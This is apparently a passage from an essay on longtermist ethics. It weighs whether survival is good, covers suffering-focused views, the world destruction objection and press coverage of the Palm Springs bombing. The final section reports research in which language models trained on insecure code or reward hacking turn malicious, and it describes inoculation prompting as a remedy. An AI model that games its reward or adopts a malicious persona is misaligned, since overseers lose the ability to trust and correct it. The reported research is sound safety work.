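MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive, "so that it is valuable to raise rather than lower S". If F were −10%, with S still at 80%, the future would be worth −8%. Making survival certain would lower that to −10%, while making every surviving future the best feasible one would raise it by 88 points. The ratio would then no longer measure how much more important one task is than the other, because increasing the chance of survival would do harm.

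The inputs that produce the largest ratios also bring F closest to zero. Suppose someone puts F at 1%, then realises she left out a 1% chance of a future as bad as the best feasible future is good. Including it brings F to just below zero (0.99 × 1% − 1%). If she had started with F at 10%, the omitted chance would have to be about 9% to have the same effect. If the bad future contains as much suffering as the best one contains happiness, and the suffering weight w is 10, the bad future is ten times as bad as the best one is good, so a 1% chance of it is enough to cancel an F of 10%.

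MacAskill's own tentative weight for bads is not far from that. In a footnote about draft work on moral uncertainty, or how to take into account not knowing which moral view is correct, he estimates that bads such as suffering should count around 4 to 10 times as much as goods such as happiness. A figure in that range could come from averaging. Someone who is 90% confident that w is 1 and 10% confident that it is 50 has an average of 5.9. But she can't take a simple average if she gives any credence to a lexical view, because that view has no finite weight to include. MacAskill also gives no units for his comparison, so his 4 to 10 may not measure the same thing as w in the invented example.

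If it does, his range includes that example's break-even weight of 8.5, and survival would be good at the lower end of the range and bad at the upper end. MacAskill still suspects that securing good things deserves more work than reducing s-risks, though he is "far from certain". He expects future people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad things, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. His first reason is a forecast, so someone with the same moral weight but a more pessimistic forecast could reach the opposite conclusion.

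### Which futures a rescue would save

Both calculations above treat the chance of survival and the quality of the future as independent. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, argues that they may not be. Suppose we don't know whether human psychology is peaceful or violent. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, but a world war is more likely in the violent one, so someone who prevents a war of extinction has probably saved a violent civilisation. If that civilisation's future would be very bad, the war would have prevented something worse than extinction. On these assumptions, one might support asteroid defence but oppose work to prevent nuclear war.

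Forethought's supplement gives a numerical example of a milder version. In it, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. Before any rescue, F averages 10%. If we learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our help, the chance that we live in the badly run world rises to 95%, and the expected value of the future we saved falls to 1.9%, about a fifth of the earlier average.

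A small change in the inputs removes even that. If F in the badly run world were −1% instead of 1%, the average would be 9%, but the saved future would be worth nothing in expectation. At −3%, the average would still be 8%, but preventing the catastrophe would do harm. Someone could therefore be right that the future is good on average but wrong to conclude that preventing extinction is good. The supplement also mentions an argument in the other direction. If computers can in principle do far more with the same hardware than we suppose, then AI is more dangerous, but a future in which we control it is more valuable. MacAskill and Trammell think this argument is weaker, but call the question debatable.

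Trammell's example also leaves out wars that don't kill everyone. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, argues that reducing extinction risk could be good even if the future would be worse than extinction, because the same work prevents smaller catastrophes that would leave the survivors with a worse future. This applies to nuclear war, which is much more likely to cause a collapse than to kill everyone.

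### The argued estimates

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) try to establish by argument whether that value is positive or negative. They first model today's civilisation spreading through space with its humans, farmed animals and wild animals. The result is positive if each animal's welfare is weighted by its number of neurons, but negative if it is weighted by the square root of that number. The square root gives small animals more relative weight, since a being with a million times as many neurons as an insect then counts only a thousand times as much, and insects and spiders outnumber humans by at least a hundred million to one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that changing any of several other shaky assumptions could also reverse the result, and they don't use it to decide whether the expected value is positive.

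Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely more on an argument about what future agents will want. Those agents' preferences could be parallel to the ones we would have after careful reflection, meaning that they value what we would value. They could be anti-parallel, meaning that they value exactly what we would want to avoid, or orthogonal, meaning that they concern things that are neutral to us. There are so many possible preferences that exact opposition to ours would be a strange coincidence. An AI system that only wanted paperclips, for example, would have orthogonal preferences and no particular dislike of flourishing lives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect future agents to spend far more on deliberately creating happiness than misery.

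They draw a conclusion about the average and do not claim that most futures will be good. They think good futures will contain more net value than bad futures contain net disvalue, because someone in the good futures will be trying to produce value, while most bad futures will not involve anyone trying to produce suffering. In the invented example, the number in the happiness column for the good future would be much larger than the number in the suffering column for the terrible one. They judge that settling space has positive expected value on a majority, though not an overwhelming majority, of views on which only welfare matters, and negative expected value only on views that give suffering relatively strong priority.

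Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise that the weak point in their argument is suffering that nobody intends, such as that of mistreated digital minds. They say we don't know whether such minds would be happy or unhappy by default, and they hope that even a little concern for them would prevent much of this suffering.

They give little weight to the popular idea that we should survive now and let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. In one of their illustrations, again with made-up numbers, we are equally unsure whether future agents will be good or indifferent, and whether suffering should have priority.

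| Value of settling space | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
| If suffering has priority | −100 | −10 |
| If happiness also counts | −5 | 100 |

The average of the four cells is −3.75. If good agents found out that suffering has priority, they would stay at home, which changes the −10 to 0 and the average to −1.25. The worst cell doesn't change, because indifferent agents would go anyway, so the option to turn back is available mainly in futures that would be less bad without it.

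Pilz, Bergman and colleagues wrote a response explaining why reducing extinction risk could be negative in expectation. They also recommend a 2021 critique by Anthony DiGiovanni, who grants that Brauner and Grosse-Holz are probably right if one is a utilitarian who doesn't weigh suffering much more heavily than happiness. DiGiovanni defends giving suffering more weight, but he also makes an empirical argument that could persuade people who weigh the two equally.

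Many longtermists think that value is complex, so a very good future needs autonomy, friendship, knowledge and much else together. Suffering seems simple, since intense pain is bad by itself. If both claims are true, agents whose aims only partly match ours might achieve little of what we value and still cause a lot of suffering. The mixed future would then be much worse than its description suggests, and only the rare futures that got everything right would be very good. This is a serious problem for optimists who believe that value is complex, but not for classical hedonists, who think that bliss is as simple as pain.

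Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, which studies how moral concern expands, is also sceptical, although he gives suffering no extra weight and treats one unit of value as equal to one unit of disvalue. In 2022 he listed the main reasons to expect a good future, such as moral progress and incentives to cooperate, and the main reasons to expect a bad one, such as factory farming and the use of suffering as a threat. He then scored how strongly each one counted. When he combined the scores by different methods, the result was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. It was almost never highly positive.

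These percentages describe how one person's scores add up under different methods, not the probability that the future will be bad, and Anthis himself advises taking them with "golf balls of salt". They do show that someone can doubt the value of survival on factual grounds alone. Anthis gives a lot of weight to how humans have treated beings with no power, such as farmed animals, whereas Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect a more capable and reflective civilisation to end much of that mistreatment. Neither side can test its expectation against a civilisation other than our own.

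### What would follow extinction

All of these estimates start by comparing survival with nothing, but something might replace us. If p is the chance that another civilisation takes our place, the value of preventing extinction is

(value of a future with humanity) − p × (value of a future with the replacement)

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that a replacement would probably share less of what we would value on reflection. This matters most to pessimists. A person with w = 10, who values survival at −13.5, would prefer extinction if nothing replaced humanity. But if there is a 50% chance of a replacement worth −40, extinction is worth −20, and she should prefer that humanity survive. For an optimist with w = 1, who values survival at 68.4, a 50% chance of a replacement worth 40 lowers the value of preventing extinction to 48.4, so he still wants to prevent it.

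DiGiovanni accepts the structure of this argument and asks how bad the replacement would have to be. If the probability of replacement is p, a pessimist should favour human survival only if the replacement would be more than 1/p times as bad as we would be. If p is 50%, that means more than twice as bad. He doubts we know that a replacement would be that much worse, since humans are the only technological species we have observed. A later civilisation would also have less time to spread and could settle less of space, which limits the harm it could do. Forethought's supplement puts p fairly high. It estimates that other animals on Earth would more likely than not produce a civilisation eventually if only humans died out, and that there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did.

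Even without another civilisation, wild animals would probably survive human extinction. Humans have so far reduced their numbers by destroying habitat, so someone who thinks most wild lives are bad has a reason to want humans to survive, at least if they stay on Earth. DiGiovanni considers this one of the best suffering-focused arguments for survival, but he thinks the danger of humans spreading wild animals outweighs it. He supposes a one-in-a-million chance that humans create wild animals, real or simulated, on the scale of a million Earths. The expected addition is one Earth's worth of wild animals, which would cancel the benefit even if humans had ended all wild suffering on this Earth. The result depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which he offers as a conservative guess.

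If a misaligned AI system killed us, it would already be here to take our place. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that on nearly every moral view, a future guided by human values would be better than one guided by an AI with arbitrary goals, and that pessimists therefore have extra reason to work on making AI safe. DiGiovanni very tentatively finds it plausible that such a system would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Someone who wants to minimise suffering could therefore support work against AI takeover if they accept the first view, and be indifferent or opposed to it if they accept the second, without changing their ethics or their opinion of humanity.

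There may also be suffering elsewhere that only a surviving humanity could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that there is a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings or other things we would care about. They suppose that, in that case, future agents would spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on reducing what is bad there. They also guess that those agents will spend 40 times as much on aims parallel to ours as on opposite ones. If these guesses are right, then of every 100 units spent on parallel or opposite aims, about 2.5 would create suffering and, on average, about 5 would relieve it, so even someone who cared only about suffering should want humanity to survive.

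DiGiovanni keeps the other guesses but thinks the ratio is at most 10 to 1, because people who believe they are doing good may increase suffering by spreading life. This gives about 10 units creating suffering and 4.5 relieving it. The estimate changes sign at a ratio of roughly 20 to 1, and we have no evidence that could show whether the true ratio is above or below that.

### If nobody can tell

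*Axiological Cluelessness*, the 2025 preprint mentioned earlier, starts from this kind of ignorance. The usual case for preventing extinction requires a forecast over at least a hundred million years, and the preprint points out that long-range forecasts have a poor record. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead. Even "superforecasters", who have unusually good records, make errors roughly twice as large a year before an event as just before it. The preprint adds Karl Popper's argument that the growth of knowledge shapes history and that nobody can predict what people will come to know, because predicting it would mean already knowing it.

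Strong axiological cluelessness, as the preprint calls it, is the view that we have no information about whether the distant future will be good or bad. If so, we should treat the two as equally likely, and the expected value of the long-term future is zero. The value of reducing extinction risk then comes mostly from saving the people alive at the time. Bostrom valued a cut in risk of one millionth of one percentage point at a hundred million lives, but on this view it would save about 80 lives in expectation in a world of eight billion people. The preprint finds that some global health charities would then do more good for the same money.

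The poor record of forecasting supports this less firmly than it seems to. We can expect future people to prefer pleasure to pain without being able to predict elections or economic growth. And if advanced technology lets someone lock in a set of values this century, a forecast only has to reach as far as the lock-in. The result of treating good and bad as equally likely also depends on what they are measured by. The preprint applies the rule to the net value of the future. Someone could instead apply it to happiness and suffering separately and expect 50 units of each, which would make the future worth zero at w = 1 but −450 at w = 10.

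Most people who feel unsure about the distant future hold something closer to the weak form, on which we know a little, but so little that we should adjust our calculations for it. The result then depends heavily on how many people we expect to live. If the future has a 51% chance of being good and a 49% chance of being equally bad, the expected value is only 2% of the original estimate, which reduces Bostrom's hundred million lives to two million. That is still an enormous benefit from a tiny cut in risk, but it would be only two lives if the expected population were ten billion instead of 10^16. The moral weight given to suffering also matters far more than usual when the odds are so close to even, since any weight above about 1.04 would make the expected value negative.

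## Handling the objection that the view favours ending the world

The most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would make killing everyone a duty. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) traces the objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own theory, on which no good could make up for certain evils. The English version comes from *Negative Utilitarianism* (R. N. Smart 1958), a short reply to Popper. Smart imagines a ruler who could end all human life instantly and painlessly, and argues that negative utilitarianism would require the ruler to do it.

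1. On negative utilitarianism, the right act is whichever leads to the least suffering.
2. If the people now alive go on living, some of them will suffer before they die of natural causes.
3. If the ruler ended all human life painlessly, that suffering would never happen.
4. So no other act open to the ruler would lead to less suffering.
5. So, on negative utilitarianism, the ruler has a duty to do it.
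6. But doing it would be wicked.
7. So negative utilitarianism is false.

Step 4 assumes that nothing worse would come after us. Only humans die in Smart's example, so wild animals would go on suffering and, as the previous section described, another civilisation might replace ours. A negative utilitarian can therefore doubt that the ruler's act would minimise suffering in the real world. This doesn't fully answer Smart, who could change the example so that all sentient life ends permanently.

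Popper also held that we should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny, and a ruler who killed everyone would presumably violate both principles. Smart replied that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, and if everyone were killed there would be no long run. He thought that even someone who kept the two principles as independent rules should let the duty to reduce suffering override them, but a person who believes in independent prohibitions need not accept that. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, wrote in a later chapter also called *Negative utilitarianism* that a charitable reader should not take Popper to be a negative utilitarian in this sense.

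The objection affects some suffering-focused views more than others. People who hold an absolute or strict lexical view, and who think the best outcome always determines the right act, have to accept step 5 even in a paradise where the only remaining suffering is mild and brief. Someone with a lexical threshold view would not favour ending that paradise, but might favour ending a world that contained torture. For someone who only gives suffering extra weight, the answer depends on how much happiness the future holds. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to avoid the objection by revising negative utilitarianism to count frustrated needs, including the need for autonomy. When meeting some people's needs would frustrate other people's, he defers the case for a fuller ethical analysis. Killing people who want to live would be such a case.

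### The replacement parallel

R. N. Smart thought ordinary utilitarians could explain why the ruler's act is wicked, because many of the lives it ended would have been happy. Knutsson replies that these utilitarians face a similar problem if the ruler could also create new beings to take our place. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
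|---|---|---|---|
| The present people live on | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| They die painlessly and nobody replaces them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They die painlessly and happier beings replace them | 200 | 20 | 180 |

A traditional utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, should kill everyone and create the replacements. A negative utilitarian would consider this the worst of the three options, because it leads to the most suffering. Even if the present people lived in a paradise without any suffering, a traditional utilitarian should still replace them with beings who would have slightly more happiness in total.

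Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because of this problem. According to Knutsson, academic writers have barely mentioned the problem since, although they still cite Smart's objection to negative utilitarianism.

A traditional utilitarian would also have to favour ending the world without replacement if the future would contain more suffering than happiness. J. J. C. Smart thought this could trouble only a pessimist like Schopenhauer, who believed that sentient beings are mostly more miserable than happy. Knutsson points out that most people alive today could be happy and the total for the whole future could still be negative. Even the present total is uncertain once animals count. He cites two experts who scored the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7, but one gave chickens raised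 for meat 3 and the other −8.

Defenders of traditional utilitarianism can answer that their theory favours killing everyone in fewer situations. Knutsson objects that nobody has explained how to count possible situations. If the ruler in the table could not leave the world empty, only the traditional utilitarian would favour the killing.

They can also point to the good that replacement would bring. Torbjörn Tännsjö, who endorses Smart's objection, has written warmly of humanity stepping down in favour of wiser and happier successors, and imagines a night sky where every light is a blissful robot. Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a gradual and peaceful change in mind.

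Knutsson thinks that killing to prevent something terrible is less objectionable than killing to create more happiness. He compares the first kind of killing to putting down an injured animal, or to a police officer killing someone who is about to murder others. But the animal benefits from its death and the would-be murderer is a threat, whereas most people in Smart's example are neither in agony nor threatening anyone.

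Another common answer is that we get the best results by following firm rules against killing instead of calculating the consequences each time. Knutsson replies that, on the theory, the killing would still be right if it did have the best results. A negative utilitarian could adopt the same rules for the same reason.

The parallel seems to hold for the killing, since neither theory treats a person's right not to be killed as a reason in itself. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* quotes Johan Gustafsson as conceding that objections that also apply in some form to classical utilitarianism have little force in a choice between the two theories. He looks for new objections that don't, but the reply argues that classical utilitarians face worse versions of those too.

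Total utilitarians and absolute negative utilitarians would still disagree about a nearly perfect world that ended through nobody's act. A total utilitarian would think this a terrible loss, while an absolute negative utilitarian would welcome it because it prevented a few headaches. Knutsson's parallel does not answer this objection, which is about the value of happiness. It also doesn't affect critics who believe in rights, because they can reject both theories. Someone who gives priority to reducing suffering can believe in rights too, in which case Smart's argument fails at its first step.

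### Doubts about survival from other starting points

Some philosophers question the value of survival without relying on negative utilitarianism. In *Would extinction be so bad?*, Crisp (2021) asks whether someone who could deflect an asteroid from the Earth should do so. He borrows a test from C. I. Lewis, in which you imagine living through every painful and pleasant experience that will ever occur if life continues. Crisp would decline to live through them all. He also thinks it is "not unreasonable" to believe that no amount of good could counterbalance an hour of torture. He says most of us may underestimate how bad torture is because its survivors find they can't convey it.

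One weakness of the test is that nobody can imagine so many lives. Another is that a single person who lived through all of them would undergo every torture in the future, which no actual person will. We might refuse because we dread the torture, without having judged the whole. Crisp's conclusion leaves room for such doubts. He writes that, if the view about torture is correct, the best outcome would be for the asteroid to hit. Quoting that sentence alone misreports him, because he ends by saying that he does not claim extinction would be good, only that it might be and that the question deserves more attention.

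Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives suffering no special weight. He grants that a future's value is its total human pleasure minus its total human pain, and questions only whether we should maximise expected value. He gives the example of a birdwatcher who can visit one reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected number, but it seems reasonable to choose the first. Pettigrew uses Lara Buchak's decision theory, which allows people to give extra weight to the worse outcomes and less to the better ones.

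He applies the theory to four possible futures, measured in years of extraordinarily happy human life. The weight of an outcome is the chance of doing at least that well, raised to the power of 1.5, minus the chance of doing better, raised to the same power. The power of 1.5 represents moderate risk aversion. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight with moderate risk aversion |
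|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 6.7 million |

The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but it gets only about a fifth of the weight. Preventing extinction makes both more likely by the same proportion. On these assumptions, a moderately risk-averse person should prefer a hypothetical charity that works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity over one that reduces the risk of extinction.

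The result depends on how unlikely the long happy future is. If its probability rose above about one in 10,000 while it remained a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, the same degree of risk aversion would favour preventing extinction. Pettigrew finds that, at this level of risk aversion, his result also reverses quickly if both charities spend part of their money on improving the future. He remains agnostic about what to conclude, and hopes his paper will not lead readers to change where they donate.

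Pettigrew adds that even people who don't mind risk should decide cautiously on behalf of those who do. If a few hikers roped to a leader would refuse a dangerous climb, and she can't consult them, she should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think a simpler explanation is that she should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also point out that our choices affect who will exist, and so what attitudes to risk those people will have.

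Their main objection applies even if we should be very risk-averse. Someone who wants above all to avoid a miserable future can work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. If two actions reduce the chance of that future equally, one that leads to a happy or middling future is better than one that leads to extinction.

In *A good exit*, Handfield starts from the fact that our species will end someday. He argues that the main reasons to delay its end will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour an earlier end, which could leave those generations with a tragic conflict.

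### Three claims that need separate arguments

People who discuss these philosophers often run together three claims:

- An empty world would be better than some possible futures.
- Preventing extinction is not the top priority.
- Someone may cause harm in order to bring about extinction.

Many people would accept the claim about empty worlds if the future were bad enough. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh quote Winston Churchill, who thought the destruction of the Earth might be "a merciful deliverance" from one such future. A total utilitarian has to accept the claim for any future that would contain more suffering than happiness. This doesn't imply that we face such a future.

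The claim about priorities concerns how to use money and effort, so someone can accept it and still think extinction would be dreadful. For example, someone who is neutral about creating people might put global health first, and someone who expects a good future might work to make it even better.

The claim about harm concerns what people may do to one another, and neither of the other claims implies it. Deriving it from a ranking of outcomes requires the further premise that people may do whatever leads to the best outcome. Most of us reject that premise in ordinary cases. We think it would be wrong for a doctor to kill a healthy patient to give her organs to five others, even though more people would survive.

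Benatar, an antinatalist, also rejects violence. In an essay for The Philosophical Salon, he writes that death is a serious harm in itself, and that killing people violates their right to decide whether that harm outweighs the harm of living on. He also thinks people should be legally free to have children, though he believes having them is wrong.

A strict negative utilitarian can't appeal to rights in this way, but she could be mistaken about ethics. On many other moral views, killing everyone would be about the worst thing a person could do, and it would leave nobody to discover the error. If she takes seriously the possibility that she is mistaken, she has reason to reduce suffering in ways that people with other views can also accept.

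She also needs those people's help. Knutsson argues that negative and traditional utilitarians both have strong tactical reasons to compromise with others, because compromise makes them more likely to achieve what matters most to them. Someone who threatened what nearly everyone values would lose allies who might have helped reduce suffering.

Knutsson offers another argument that depends on a less widely accepted idea, that our choices can be evidence of what similar people will choose elsewhere. If someone with a suffering-focused view decided that her convictions entitled her to override everyone else's, she should expect more people with opposing convictions to do the same, and some of them might cause the suffering she wants to prevent.

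Harmful acts would also probably fail by her own standard. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that humanity would not end voluntarily, and that attempts to hasten its end could make a long, miserable future more likely. Such acts would certainly harm victims and their families, and it is extremely doubtful that they would reduce future suffering.

The reasons about cooperation and possible failure depend on facts about the world, and Smart removes them by imagining an act that is painless and certain to succeed. His objection therefore still counts against strict negative utilitarianism as a theory of right and wrong. But nobody is in the position of the ruler he imagines, so the example does not show that a negative utilitarian may harm anyone in real life. The 2019 writing guidelines, which Knutsson described in a later essay, responded partly to a concern that some readers might act on pessimistic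 views.

### How the press reported the Palm Springs attack

On 17 May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. KFF Health News' *Authorities Say Alleged Calif. IVF Clinic Bomber Was Critical Of Procreation* reported that investigators called the bombing terrorism and officials found "anti-pro-life" and antinatalist writings. The Intercept's *What is "Efilism," the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) explained that "anti pro-life" was misleading if taken to be about abortion, which the clinic did not offer.

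Journalists had to distinguish antinatalism from several other views. Philosophical pessimists hold that life is bad on the whole. Pro-mortalists go further and favour death, but even that doesn't establish a right to kill others. Efilism is a small online movement whose followers regard sentient life itself as the problem.

The coverage often blurred these differences. The Intercept treated efilism and antinatalism as names for one philosophy, though it separately described Benatar's academic work and reported that a leading efilist had condemned the bombing. Baxter (2025), in *Was 'efilism' the extreme ideology behind the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing?*, used "antinatalism" in the line below the headline and "pro-mortalist" in a caption. Futurism traced pro-mortalism to negative utilitarianism, which it described as limiting suffering "while maximizing pleasure", a description closer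 to ordinary utilitarianism.

Other reports were more careful. Lawfare identified the attacker's declared view as pro-mortalism and called antinatalism and efilism related ideas. The Associated Press report by Tucker, Johnson and Durkin Richer (2025), *The suspect in an attack on a California fertility clinic*, had a headline that described his belief, that nobody should populate the world, but did not label it.

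An FBI spokesperson attributed the attack to antinatalism, according to The Washington Times (2025). Benatar objected that the press had emphasised antinatalism when pro-mortalism was much more clearly connected with a supposed justification for killing. He also rejected the description of antinatalism as nihilistic, a word The New Republic used for the attacker's philosophy in *The Dark, Nihilistic Philosophy Behind the IVF Clinic Bombing*. Antinatalists think it matters a great deal whether we cause harm, so they are not nihilists about value, who think nothing matters morally.

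Benatar also simplifies in his essay when he writes that negative utilitarianism, taken to its logical conclusion, opposes having children. This overlooks births that would prevent more suffering than they caused.

The attack does not show that any of these views generally leads to violence. The attacker had reported mental health problems, and we can't infer from his case how most people with similar beliefs behave. Benatar compares the attacker to Christians who have killed abortion providers, whose crimes give other Christians no reason to abandon their faith.

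## Reporting what each view recommends in practice

People who disagree about whether survival is good on balance often support the same projects. The table applies the four positions from the first section to six kinds of work. "Favoured" means the position gives a clear reason to support the work, though not necessarily to put it first. "Mixed" means the reasons are weak or conflict, and "disputed" means people who hold the position disagree with one another, usually about facts. The entries follow from the arguments for each position, not from a survey of people who hold it.

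| Work | Prevent extinction first | Improve the futures in which we survive | Prevent vast suffering because suffering has moral priority | Prevent vast suffering on factual or neglectedness grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing pandemics and nuclear war | Favoured: lowers the risk of extinction directly | Mixed: avoids a damaged recovery, but leaves other futures as they were | Disputed: makes the world more stable, but also makes space settlement likelier | Disputed: depends on whether survival is good on balance |
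| AI alignment | Favoured: a misaligned AI might kill everyone | Favoured: the goals of advanced AI may shape everything later | Mixed, but probably favoured: prevents indifference to suffering, but near misses could be terrible | Favoured by most: makes good futures likelier too, if near misses are avoidable |
| Preventing conflict between AI systems | Mixed: such a war could kill us, but other dangers may be more urgent | Favoured: war and threats destroy value | Favoured: threats could lead to extreme suffering | Favoured: few people work on it |
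| Widening moral concern to animals and digital minds | Mixed: makes survival more valuable, but no likelier | Favoured: most future minds may not be human | Favoured: protects the likeliest victims | Favoured: indifference has caused vast suffering before |
| Space governance | Mixed: does little about near-term extinction | Favoured: early rules may decide who controls most resources | Disputed: settlement is the main danger, but rules may not hold | Disputed: for the same reason |
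| Keeping options open | Favoured: avoids permanent mistakes | Favoured: lets later people correct the course | Mixed: helps only if those in charge care about suffering | Mixed: helps less if the worst futures come about by accident |

Keeping options open means avoiding decisions that later generations can't reverse. MacAskill proposes preventing autocracy after human-level AI arrives, making major commitments explicitly temporary, and slowing any period in which AI rapidly improves itself. He wants society to reach what he calls "viatopia", a condition from which it could guide itself to a nearly ideal future without having to know in advance what that future is.

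In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader objected to Fin Moorhouse's case for space governance on the grounds that states have struggled to agree on space treaties and a country with a decisive lead could ignore them. Moorhouse agreed that we shouldn't expect binding treaties to hold. He thinks the subject still deserves research because AI and automated factories could bring space settlement within decades, and because some policies don't depend on treaties. But he doesn't think it should become the next big cause in effective altruism.

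How much people need to do for animals and digital minds depends partly on whether a future that goes well for humans would go well for them anyway. *Help me refine the Forum's choice debate topic* explains that the EA Forum chose this question for a debate week in March 2026.

### Gloor's analysis for downside-focused views

Lukas Gloor, who co-wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on s-risks, has worked out in detail what someone should do if they mainly want to prevent bad outcomes. He calls a view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends securing very good things. The labels depend on forecasts as well as values. Gloor counts classical utilitarians as upside-focused because he thinks they are right, given their values, to be optimistic about the future. If they learned that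 the future would be very bad and that nobody could fill it with happiness, they would become downside-focused without changing their values.

He puts the boundary at the view that preventing extreme suffering is about 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as important as creating the best possible happiness. He warns that such figures mean little unless one says exactly what they compare. Still, the boundary is far above the weight of 10 that was enough to make survival bad in the earlier invented example, which shows how much the conclusion depends on the forecast.

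One reader objected that the label groups together people who agree about very little, since it could cover both an absolute negative utilitarian and a pessimistic classical utilitarian. Gloor replied that these people tend to make the same recommendations for the long-term future, even when their reasons differ. This agreement justifies using the label to discuss projects, but the label is a poor guide to anyone's moral theory.

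Gloor first argues that downside-focused people should prevent terrible futures instead of trying to create utopias. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life on Earth continues much as it is now, with one unit of suffering, and a 10% chance of a future with a million units (the million is an invented figure). Turning the first future into a paradise would prevent 0.1 units of suffering in expectation, while cutting the chance of the second by one percentage point would prevent about 10,000.

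His reasoning about extinction is more tentative. If humans died out, they could not spread suffering through space. They also couldn't relieve suffering elsewhere, but Gloor thinks this matters less because the universe looks empty. Most pandemics and nuclear wars would leave survivors, however, and he thinks there is at least an 80% chance that such a catastrophe would only delay space settlement. The survivors' descendants might then settle space with worse values, or after a more dangerous arms race. Preventing the catastrophe could therefore increase future suffering by making settlement somewhat more likely, or reduce it by making settlement go better. Gloor tentatively thinks the increase would be larger.

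He estimates that preventing all such catastrophes would make space settlement 10 to 20% more likely. This seems too high, because it would be true only if a catastrophe were otherwise certain. If the chance of one were 10%, preventing it would make settlement only 1 to 2% more likely. The benefits would shrink in the same proportion, so the correction reduces both effects without changing which is larger.

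Gloor is slightly more confident that work whose only effect was to make recovery from a collapse more likely would be bad by downside-focused standards. Real projects usually have other effects. For example, developing foods that people could produce after a disaster might only speed up a recovery that would have happened anyway and leave the survivors in a better position. He says he knows least about this part of his analysis and relies mostly on other people's judgment that humanity would recover. A fair summary is that he considers this work unpromising as a way to reduce suffering and possibly harmful, but it would be false to say that he opposes preventing nuclear war.

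Gloor is more positive about AI alignment, because an AI that cared about suffering would accept some inefficiency to avoid creating minds that suffer. But alignment research also makes near misses more likely. For example, an AI might faithfully serve people with a hateful ideology, or its makers might give it a fixed definition of suffering that left out simple digital minds. An AI with good values could also attract threats of the kind described earlier. Gloor expects most near misses to contain no more suffering than a future run by an AI with random goals, but thinks the worst could contain much more.

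He concludes that alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly good if researchers pay little attention to these dangers, and very good if they take care to avoid them. He favours systems that people can correct after a mistake, and advises against trying to give early AI systems a complete set of human values. These precautions should also appeal to someone who wants a wonderful future. He has fewer reservations about policies that prevent a race to build advanced AI.

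Gloor's advice to cooperate rests partly on moral uncertainty, like the case for compromise in the previous section. He also appeals to moral trade, in which people with different values make concessions that leave each side better off by its own values. For example, alignment researchers mainly concerned with extinction could take extra care to avoid near misses, and people who mainly want to prevent s-risks could accept efforts against pandemics as part of a fair compromise. He tells downside-focused people not to increase the risk of extinction. To illustrate why, he imagines two altruists who both think creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering, but who disagree about how the future will go. If each tried to sabotage the other's work, nothing good would come of it.

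### What the Center on Long-Term Risk is doing

In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk considered three subjects for research with large language models, the systems behind chatbots: the characters, or personas, that models develop in training, how models behave in long interactions with one another, and the use of AI to assist strategic research. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, the center's experiments that year concentrated on personas.

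The centre's researchers helped discover emergent misalignment. A model given extra training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start behaving maliciously in unrelated conversations. The centre later found that training on examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, can have the same effect. In another study, it found that the effect can occur even when the training examples contain no misbehaviour.

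The centre also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which researchers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model is less likely to behave that way without being asked. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that this helped prevent the wider misalignment that reward hacking can cause. In unpublished work, the centre has tested whether models become spiteful after training on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss.

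These experiments make it more believable that an AI could become malicious without anybody intending it. They don't show that a malicious character would persist in a much more powerful system, or that such a system would gain enough control to cause an s-risk.

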